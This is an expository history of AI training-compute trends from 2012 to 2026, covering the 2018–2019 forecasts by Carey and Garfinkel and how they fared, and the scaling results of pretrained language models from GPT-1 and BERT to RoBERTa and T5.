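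From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", the amount that 2012 methods would have needed to match the largest systems of a given year. They called this estimate speculative, since it applies a gain measured on images to games and language. They also thought that 25 was probably too low, because the AlexNet comparison measures only compute savings on what AlexNet could already do, whereas new methods also make some tasks possible for the first time. They guessed that scaling up DeepMind's early Atari system to play Go at AlphaGo's level might have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more.

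More recently, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with each year's published methods and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes gave 3.7-fold. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, far below commercial scale, so the split may be different for large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests this, since it reports that the most useful innovations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek work best at large scale. A researcher with little compute might never notice their value, which makes it hard to credit progress to algorithms or compute alone.

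Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than 700 times AlphaGo Zero's total. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached more than 500 million times AlphaGo Zero's total by early 2026.

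Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This is good evidence that pretraining loss no longer determines capability, but weaker evidence that algorithms matter more than compute, because reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute.

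OpenAI's loss data point more clearly to better methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Under a power law with a fixed exponent, compute alone could produce this speedup only if its logarithm also grew about seven times faster. A developer who had been increasing compute fourfold a year would have to increase it about 16,000-fold a year. Better algorithms or better training data are much more likely explanations, although the loss on text other than code may not have fallen as fast.

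## How safety researchers interpreted the compute trend, 2018 to 2019

Dario Amodei was leading OpenAI's AI safety team when he and Danny Hernandez measured the growth of training compute, according to *OpenAI*, a Software Engineering Daily podcast interview about the results. They opened their post by saying it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities" as long as the trend lasted. They ended by calling it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today".

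Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past growth could not show how long the trend would continue or what would happen while it did. They still thought a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough to justify starting early, because policymakers would otherwise react too late.

In *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, a conference talk in September 2018, Greg Brockman connected the compute trend to OpenAI's recent results in robotics, video games and language. He also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology.

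Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, two research fellows at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were more doubtful. Both wrote guest posts for AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on when AI might reach human level.

### Carey's estimate of when the money would run out

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) examined how long the trend would remain affordable. At the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI first published, compute rose tenfold about every 0.97 years. The price of computation fell much more slowly, tenfold every 4 years over the long run and every 12 years more recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

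Carey used AlphaGo Zero as the starting point and put its cost at about $10 million, including test runs. DeepMind's chief executive had said the hardware cost $35 million, but other projects shared it. Renting Google's chips at public prices for the final run would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

He then estimated the most anyone might spend on one experiment. The United States had spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, and the same share of GDP in 2018 would be $200 billion. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion. Specialised chips might also make computation 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend in prices would.

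| Who pays | Limit for one experiment | Years until the trend reaches it | Years with Carey's formula corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| The US government, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The last column corrects a small error in Carey's formula, which treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The correction hardly affects his conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. For the trend to continue much longer, the whole economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year, which Carey thought only extremely powerful AI could make possible. He considered Brockman's prediction of five years bold, because private companies would already have dropped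 out by then.

Carey stressed that these were upper limits. The trend could end sooner if, for example, AI research turned out to be less profitable than investors hoped.

### Brain-sized amounts of compute

Even 3.5 more years of growth would have taken the largest experiments from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days (Carey's figure) to about 13 million. Ten years would have taken them to 5.6 × 10^13. Carey compared these totals with estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain:

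| Milestone, in petaflop/s-days | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for 18 years | 200 | 6.6 million | 6.6 × 10^13 |
| One human brain for 285 years | 3,100 | 100 million | 10^15 |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 3.7 × 10^21 | none given | 3.7 × 10^31 |

The 18-year milestone represents the computation a brain performs from birth to age 18. An AI system with that much compute, a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. Estimates of the compute required vary widely because they depend on how much detail a brain simulation needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had put the brain at 3 × 10^13 operations a second, and by that estimate AlphaGo Zero had already used enough compute to reach the milestone. The middle estimate, 10^18 operations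 a second, comes from simulating the electrical behaviour of each neuron, and the trend would reach the corresponding milestone within 3.5 years. The highest estimate, 10^25, also covers the brain's chemistry, and the trend would not reach that milestone even after ten years.

The 285-year milestone allows for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, and a person playing one-hour games without a break would take 285 years to play that many. If the trend continued, this milestone would come only 14 months after the 18-year one.

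Simulating evolution means running about 10^25 neurons for a billion years. Carey expected this to take many more decades but doubted that it was necessary, because human designers supply much of what evolution had to discover.

He was unsure whether AGI would come before or after the 285-year milestone. General intelligence should need more examples than Go does. But AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human play, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, needed about a tenth as many examples. Simulating neurons may also be a wasteful way to reproduce what a brain computes.

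Carey suggested a simpler check. If the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AGI looked larger than the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, then AGI was more than six years away.

### Garfinkel's case for lower expectations

In December 2018 Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same figures could be bad news for anyone expecting rapid progress. His argument has four premises:

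1. Compute had been growing much faster than people realised.
2. The progress they had seen had therefore taken more compute than they thought, so they had overestimated the returns on it.
3. Growth this fast would meet financial and physical limits within a decade, as Carey had argued, so they had also overestimated how long it could last.
4. More compute was one of the main causes of AI progress.

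He concluded that, without some major change, progress would slow fairly soon and leave AI less advanced than people had hoped.

A power law illustrates the second premise. Suppose error on some task fell by 75% between 2012 and 2018, entirely because of compute. If compute had grown sevenfold, as under Moore's law, the exponent would be about −0.71, and a further tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by 81%. If compute had really grown 300,000-fold, the exponent would be about −0.11, and the same tenfold increase would cut the error by only 22%.

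Low returns to compute would slow progress only if the rapid growth in compute that had made up for them also stopped. In this example, if compute growth fell back to the rate of Moore's law, the error, which had fallen by 75% in one period, would fall by another 19% in the next period of the same length. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore depends on both of his claims about overestimation.

He considered this the normal way to read such data. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research and discover new drugs at the same rate, people call it "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) and worry about the future. He thought anyone who treated AI differently should give a good reason.

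Garfinkel described one way the OpenAI data might support expecting AGI sooner. Someone would first estimate the minimum compute needed to match a human brain, using evidence unrelated to recent AI progress. They would then have to show that this much compute would arrive before growth stopped, and that it would nearly be enough to train systems that do a large share of what people can do. If all three steps held, faster growth in compute would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. Even if someone did, he thought the OpenAI data would mainly change the estimate of when the threshold would arrive, and would be weak evidence that near-term AGI was likely at all.

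He also pointed out that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the trend is of little use for predicting the future.

### The 2019 forum exchange

In March 2019 *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, defended a more positive reading. Its writer reduced the disagreement to one equation:

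capability = compute × algorithms

OpenAI had shown that AI used more compute than most people thought. If people had judged AI's capabilities correctly, its algorithms must have been worse than they believed, which is close to Garfinkel's view. If they had not, AI might have been more capable than it looked. The writer thought Garfinkel's reading was the better default, but did not rule out the other because capability was hard to measure.

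A commenter objected that the equation misstates what the data show. How capability changes as compute grows is evidence about the rate of improvement, but little evidence about how good algorithms are at any one time. This criticism of the equation is fair, but it does not affect Garfinkel's own argument, which was about returns on added compute.

Another commenter asked what would follow if people could measure how far AI was from human level, for example by how much practice a system needed to master Atari games. The writer agreed that Garfinkel would then be right, if people had known both the distance and the rate of progress before OpenAI published its figures. The commenter replied that experienced researchers do have a rough sense of both. People who forecast by extending that progress, without knowing how much compute went into it, should now expect human-level AI later, while someone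 who forecasts from the compute of a brain can reasonably expect it sooner.

Much of the remaining discussion was about Carey's milestones. The post's writer thought they were too high because they measured the computation needed to simulate a physical brain, not the useful work the brain does. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated, matching its computation over a childhood takes only about 66,000 petaflop/s-days. The writer expected a project of roughly this size within five years, even if growth slowed.

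The post compared AlphaZero to a blackbird by neuron count. One reader thought the comparison reflected badly on AlphaZero, since a blackbird copes with the real world and cannot practise over millions of lives. Another doubted that raw operations could measure a brain, because communication between machines often limits speed in large clusters.

A later reader questioned the comparison between training and childhood, because researchers try many designs and settings before a final run, and that search looks more like evolution than like one person growing up. On this view, the 18-year milestone leaves out much of the relevant compute, and the real requirement would be somewhere below the evolutionary total, depending on how much human foresight can shorten the search.

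Others disputed the limits on growth. They expected chipmakers to respond to demand by building more factories and designing chips specifically for AI, which would make supply grow faster than the old trend.

### Trillion-dollar training runs and an AI winter

One forum user later recalled that, between about 2018 and 2021, at least a few people drew a bleaker conclusion from the trend. They extended the 3.4-month doubling time and found that a training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, which nobody could pay. They therefore expected an AI winter, the kind of collapse Piekniewski had predicted, unless AGI arrived first.

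This is the recollection of one person, who names nobody, but the arithmetic follows from Carey's figures. Going from $10 million to $1 trillion takes five tenfold increases, which at 1.1 to 1.4 years each would be complete in 2024 or 2025.

The last step of the argument does not follow from the one before it. Unaffordable growth has to slow, but spending can level off or rise more gradually without collapsing. An AI winter would follow only if investors had funded AI on the assumption that compute would keep growing at the old pace, and lost interest when it did not.

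### The forecasts against events

The trend ended when staying on it would still have cost far less than the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that a run large enough to stay on the trend in 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Readers of Lyzhov's analysis suggested that the trend ended because of disruptions in the supply of chips and the lack of products that would pay for larger models.

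Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Data from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, allow a comparison with Carey's assumptions:

| | Carey, 2018 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 11-fold a year | 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Tenfold fall in the price of computation | Every 4 to 12 years | About every 6 years, at the rate since 2023 |
| Tenfold rise in training cost | Every 1.1 to 1.4 years | Every 1.8 years |
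| Largest training run | 10^27 operations by early 2022 | 5 × 10^26 operations |

The last figure is for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, and is about half of what the trend implied for early 2022. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

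Carey estimated the fall in prices well, and his error came from OpenAI's growth rate. His limit on company spending now looks low if applied to total budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But that money also paid for serving customers and running experiments, so it does not show that anyone has spent $20 billion on a single training run.

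AI progress did not slow when compute growth did, partly because the pace of improvement under a power law depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. Fivefold growth a year therefore gives about two-thirds of the pace of 11-fold growth. Better algorithms and data can make up the difference, and *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) includes a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

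Developers also changed how they used their compute, which did not require the largest training run to grow faster. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's combined capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

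The size of that run has also become a poorer guide because large developers spend much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods, as the news site Transformer explained in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Garfinkel was right to warn that the best-funded project might not determine the pace of the field.

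He was also right that the growth was too fast to last, since it had already stopped when he wrote. His conclusion was wrong because he had allowed for "major changes to the status quo" but not expected them. Developers turned from board games to text and later added reasoning, and each change gave them more from a given amount of compute than the record up to 2018 would have suggested.

His exception for a fixed threshold has held up better than he expected. Grok 4's training compute was 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, close to Carey's middle estimate for an 18-year childhood, and AI systems of about that scale or smaller now do much skilled work. At fivefold annual growth from GPT-3, the largest runs would also have passed the lower estimate in *On AI and Compute* by about 2023, within the five years its writer gave. The match is still weak evidence for the brain comparison, because Carey's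 estimates for a childhood span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so almost any outcome would have fallen within them. Language models also learn from far more text than a child hears.

Carey's basic argument about money still applies, but with later dates. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, You (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. After that, You (2026) expects further scaling to require "an economic transformation", much as Carey said in 2018.

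## Pretrained language models from GPT-1 to T5, 2018 to 2019

No language model in 2018 was trained with nearly as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the system Carey based his forecasts on. GPT-1, which OpenAI released that June, used less than one petaflop/s-day of compute, under a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. By October 2019, Google had trained a language model with 94 times as many parameters as GPT-1, on nearly 200 times as much text. The papers about these models were mostly about training methods, but several also compared models of different sizes.

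| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters of largest version | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | About 4 GB of books |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 340 million | 16 GB of books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | Facebook | 355 million | 160 GB, mostly news and web pages |
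| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 174 GB, mostly news and web pages |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | 750 GB of web pages |

A gigabyte of English text is roughly 200 million words.

### Next-word prediction, fine-tuning and the Transformer

All six models are Transformers. A Transformer represents each token of a passage as a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention replaces each token's list with a weighted average of the lists for other tokens, using weights that depend on the passage. For the word "it", for example, the network can give a large weight to the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

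OpenAI and Nvidia trained their GPT models to predict the next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(passage) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

The network predicts each token using only the tokens before it, since otherwise its input could include the token being predicted. Every token in a text serves as a training example, without any human labeling.

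Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

After pretraining, developers fine-tuned most of these models on labelled examples of one task, as vision researchers did with image networks.

### GPT-1

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 for 100 passes over about 7,000 unpublished books. The books contain about 800 million words, so the run took about 0.65 petaflop/s-days of compute if each word counts as one token. The team then fine-tuned the model separately on 12 tasks, such as answering school reading-comprehension questions, and beat the best earlier results on nine.

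Most of the benefit came from pretraining. Training the same network on the labelled examples alone lowered its average score on eight tasks from 74.7 to 59.9. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network that Baidu had measured, lowered the score from 74.7 to 69.1.

Radford and colleagues trained only one size of model, but they also tested it on four tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. Its scores on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining. The researchers suspected that the model was learning the tasks because this helped it predict text.

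### BERT's six sizes

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *BERT* that a model reading only from left to right cannot use the words after a gap. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the model to predict the original tokens using the text on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document.

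The smaller version of BERT has about as many parameters as GPT-1. It averaged 79.6 across eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1. The larger version reached 82.1. Changing the training method and using four times as much text therefore added 4.5 points, and tripling the parameters added 2.5.

Devlin and colleagues also tested the effect of the training method separately from that of the text. They trained a model of BERT's smaller size from left to right on the same text as BERT. On SQuAD, which tests whether a system can pick the answer out of a paragraph, this model scored 77.8, while a model that used the words on both sides scored 87.9. Tripling BERT's size added only 2.4 points on the same test.

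They also trained models of several sizes for the same number of steps, five of which are in the table. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. The parameter counts in the first, second and fourth rows are estimates from the number of layers and their width.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Perplexity on hidden tokens | MultiNLI | MRPC |
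|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 45 million | 5.84 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| 6 | 768 | 66 million | 4.68 | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| 12 | 768 | 110 million | 3.99 | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| 12 | 1,024 | 180 million | 3.54 | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | 3.23 | 86.6% | 87.8% |

The MRPC results were the surprising ones, because the task has only 3,600 labelled training examples and a large network would ordinarily memorize so small a dataset. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help even on very small tasks, provided the models have had enough pretraining. Earlier studies had kept the pretrained model fixed and used its outputs as features, and they had found mixed results from enlarging it.

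The sixth model had six layers and as many parameters as the model in the second row, but it divided its self-attention into three parallel parts, called heads, instead of 12. It scored 80.6% on MultiNLI, 1.3 points lower than the model in the second row. A model's shape could therefore still matter at a fixed size, at least in small models.

### GPT-2's four sizes

With GPT-2, OpenAI tested whether a model could learn to do tasks from next-word prediction alone, without the fine-tuning it had used for GPT-1. For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. This gave them about eight million documents that somebody had found interesting or funny. They trained four models on this text and tested them zero-shot, meaning without further training, on existing benchmarks. OpenAI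 released the models in stages because of concerns about misuse.

LAMBADA, one of these benchmarks, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can do so only if they have read much of the preceding text. WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank are standard text datasets for measuring perplexity.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity |
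|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 37.5 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 17.5 | 35.8 |
| Best earlier result | 59.2% | 18.3 | 46.5 |

The largest model beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, although the earlier systems had usually trained on text from the same dataset. The exception was the Billion Word Benchmark, which has its sentences in shuffled order, so preceding sentences do not help predict the next one.

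Radford and colleagues described the improvement with size as log-linear across tasks. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose more slowly than that. Each doubling of the parameters added about six percentage points at first, then four, then three. The perplexities fit a power law better. The logarithm of perplexity gives the loss, and comparing the losses of the smallest and largest models gives exponents between −0.06 and −0.09 on six of the datasets. Kaplan and colleagues published an exponent of −0.076 a year later. The data for this calculation were available in February 2019, though four models are too few to establish a formula.

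All four models still underfit their training text. Perplexity was similar on training and held-out pages and fell on both as the models grew, and further training was still lowering it on held-out pages. A model short of data would have kept improving on its training pages while getting worse on new ones. Even at 1.5 billion parameters, performance was therefore limited by model size or training length, and OpenAI could expect gains from increasing either. The paper does not report how long training lasted, so the amount of compute used is uncertain.

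Radford and colleagues wrote that their measurements were much noisier than those of Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, but suggested that similar trends continued beyond a billion parameters.

The model did poorly on most practical tasks. When the researchers prompted it for summaries by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, it scored 21.4, barely more than the 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. The largest model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the smallest answered less than 1%. It did better at translating French into English, scoring 11.5 on a standard measure, although only about 10 megabytes of French remained in its training data after the researchers tried to remove all foreign-language pages. The best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5.

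Overlap between the training text and the test passages explains little of this. When Radford and colleagues removed every LAMBADA passage that shared an eight-word sequence with the training pages, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### Megatron-LM and models too large for one chip

The next obstacle was memory. The fast ImageNet runs of 2017 split each batch among many GPUs, a method that requires every GPU to hold a complete copy of the model. Training also takes more memory than the parameters alone, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for each one. A model with 1.2 billion parameters fit on one of Nvidia's leading GPUs, but one with 8.3 billion did not.

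Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, divided the arithmetic within each layer among eight GPUs. Much of that arithmetic consists of multiplying an input X by a large table of parameters A, applying a nonlinear function f, and multiplying the result by a second table B. They split A by columns into A₁ and A₂ (for two GPUs), which gives

f(XA) = [f(XA₁), f(XA₂)]

Each GPU can calculate its own part without waiting for the other. It then multiplies that part by the matching rows of B, and the GPUs add their results once. Splitting A by rows would have required the GPUs to exchange numbers before applying f, because f(a + b) does not generally equal f(a) + f(b). Self-attention was easier to divide, since its heads are already computed independently.

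With 64 groups of eight GPUs, Shoeybi and colleagues reached 15.1 × 10^15 operations a second, about three-quarters of the speed possible if dividing the work had not slowed the GPUs. The largest model processed 157 billion tokens in about nine days. Its training compute was about 91 petaflop/s-days by the usual formula and 139 by chip time. Part of the difference arises because the GPUs discarded intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them later.

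Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 19.3 with 355 million parameters to 12.8 with 2.5 billion and 10.8 with 8.3 billion. This implies that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, scales as a power of parameter count with an exponent of about −0.07. LAMBADA accuracy for the same three models rose from 45.2% to 61.7% and 66.5%. The larger models also reached a given perplexity in fewer training steps.

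The gains hold only within Nvidia's series. OpenAI's model with 345 million parameters had a perplexity of 26.4 on WikiText-103, much worse than the 19.3 of Nvidia's model of nearly the same size. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from its training text, while Nvidia had removed only the test articles. Relevant training text probably helped more on this benchmark than doubling the model's size, since even OpenAI's 762-million-parameter version did worse than Nvidia's smallest model.

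Shoeybi and colleagues also enlarged BERT, which had seemed to have reached a limit. Other researchers had found that a version with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than the one with about 340 million. The fault was in the order of operations within each layer. Each layer includes a step called normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. After the Nvidia team moved it, larger models trained stably and improved again:

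| Parameters | Perplexity on hidden tokens | MultiNLI | RACE (school reading tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 1.58 | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.30 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| 3.9 billion | 1.16 | 91.4% | 89.5% |

Before this correction, a careful researcher could have concluded from the available evidence that BERT had stopped benefiting from scale.

### T5's tests of data and compute

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) compared the many pretraining methods that had appeared since GPT-1. The researchers treated every task as producing output text from input text. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", for example, the model should output "Das ist gut." This let them use the same model and training procedure for every task and change one choice at a time.

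The T5 team first pretrained the same model on about 34 billion tokens from each of several collections. The largest, 6.1 terabytes of web text with little filtering, gave the worst results on every task. Removing menus, error messages, duplicates and other junk left 745 gigabytes and raised the GLUE score from 81.5 to 83.3. A 17-gigabyte collection, chosen by Reddit score as OpenAI had done, gave 84.0.

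Pretraining text helped most when it resembled the task. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tests, a model pretrained on Wikipedia and books scored 73.2, compared with 71.4 for one pretrained on the filtered web text. Almost all of the difference came from one reading test based largely on fiction, where the score nearly doubled from 25.8 to 50.9.

Raffel and colleagues then gave the model less and less distinct text, repeating it to keep the total at 34 billion tokens:

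| Distinct tokens | Number of repeats | GLUE | SQuAD (exact answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 34 billion | None | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 |

Half a billion tokens were thus nearly as good as 34 billion for this model and this amount of training. When the researchers used far fewer tokens, the loss on the training text dropped sharply, a sign that the model was memorizing it. They expected larger models to memorize more readily, so the result does not mean that the 11-billion-parameter version could have been trained as well on so little text.

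Raffel and colleagues also studied how best to use four times as much compute, which could go to a model four times as large, four times as many training tokens, or a doubling of both. They found that larger models and longer training both helped, and that larger models generally gave an additional benefit. Three months later, Kaplan and colleagues answered a similar question with a formula, under which four times as much compute should go to a model about 2.75 times as large, trained on about 1.45 times as many tokens. Raffel and colleagues could not have derived such a rule from a single fourfold increase, because it could not show whether the best division changes as compute grows.

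Google's team then combined the best choices in a model with 11 billion parameters, which set records on many benchmarks.

### RoBERTa and the limits of these comparisons

From GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI multiplied the parameters by 13 and the text by ten, replaced books with web pages, and doubled the length of the passages the model could process. Comparing the two models therefore can't show which change mattered. Comparing model sizes within one paper removes most of these differences, but the larger models still used more compute because they trained for as many steps as the smaller ones. A smaller model trained for longer might have performed as well.

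Facebook's *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a model could gain from longer training. The researchers kept the architecture of the larger BERT and changed only how they trained it. They first dropped the task of judging whether one passage followed another, hid different tokens each time a passage came up, used only full-length passages, and processed 8,000 passages per step instead of 256. They then added more text, and after that more steps. "Passages processed" below includes repeats. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer.

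| Model | Text | Passages processed, relative to BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 1 | 81.8 | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 3.2 | 87.3 | 89.0% |
| With more text | 160 GB | 3.2 | 87.7 | 89.3% |
| With longer training | 160 GB | 9.6 | 88.7 | 90.0% |
| With still longer training | 160 GB | 16 | 89.4 | 90.2% |

RoBERTa's largest gain over BERT on MultiNLI, 2.4 points, came on BERT's own training text, where the researchers had both changed the training method and tripled the amount of training. Using ten times as much text then added only 0.3 points, and training five times as long on that text added another 0.9. In separate tests on the smaller BERT, the changes to the method moved the MultiNLI score by less than a point each, so the extra training probably accounts for much of the 2.4-point gain, though the effects may differ in the larger model.

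Even the comparison of 16 with 160 gigabytes does not isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the additions included news, stories and web pages. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had increased size and diversity together. Their longest training run still showed no sign of overfitting.

The result cast doubt on other claims of progress. A month earlier, a model called XLNet had beaten BERT with a new training objective that predicts tokens in varying orders. But XLNet had also trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and processed four times as many passages. RoBERTa kept BERT's original task of filling in hidden tokens and scored 88.5 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for XLNet. Liu and colleagues concluded that "mundane details like dataset size and training time" might matter more, relative to architecture and objective, than people had thought.

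Parameter counts were also a poor guide to training compute. By the usual formula, BERT took at most about 3 petaflop/s-days and the final RoBERTa about 52. RoBERTa's figure is more than half that of Nvidia's largest GPT-style model, which had 23 times as many parameters. The models in BERT's size comparison had therefore all stopped training early. The comparison showed that larger models were better after a million steps, but not how large a model to train with a given compute budget.

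### Books and web pages

Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's developers, later credited much of its success to the variety of its training text. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that models trained on a narrow range of text, as GPT-1 was, did not generalize well to other tasks, even as they got better at predicting that kind of text. He said models began to generalize only when OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He remembered giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a rough version of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

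Amodei, speaking from memory, thought GPT-1 had been trained on fan fiction, but the paper describes the training text as unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. Still, the GPT-2 paper gives a plausible mechanism for his account. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, and novels contain fewer. For example, an article may quote a French sentence and then give its English meaning, and a model that learns to predict such pages has to learn some translation.

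Varied training text was not enough by itself. The smallest GPT-2 model was the same size as GPT-1, had nearly the same design, and trained on the same web pages as the largest GPT-2 model, but it answered fewer than 1% of the factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues found that models beat trivial methods at question answering and translation only once they were large enough. Nobody published results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only on books, so the share of the improvement due to the text remains unknown. Raffel and colleagues' dataset comparison only partly supports Amodei, because they fine-tuned their models and found that narrow text sometimes worked better when it resembled the task.

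### Why the gains looked like progress in language processing

Most of these papers presented their models as better tools for existing language tasks. To use BERT for a new task, a developer needed labelled examples, often thousands, and ended up with a separate copy of the model for each task. These models were a great improvement for companies that sorted reviews or searched documents. But training on labelled examples for each task was what Chollet meant by buying skill with training data, and it did not address Marcus's complaint that networks failed on examples unlike those in their training.

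High benchmark scores had lost some of their credibility. BERT scored 93.2 on the original SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2, but Jia and Liang had already shown that one added sentence could mislead systems that did well on it. SWAG is a common-sense test in which systems choose the most plausible continuation of a described situation. BERT scored 86.3%, compared with 85.0% for a human expert and 78.0% for GPT-1, the best earlier result quoted in the BERT paper. Most people would have suspected a flaw in the test before concluding that a model trained to fill in blanks had more common sense than a person.

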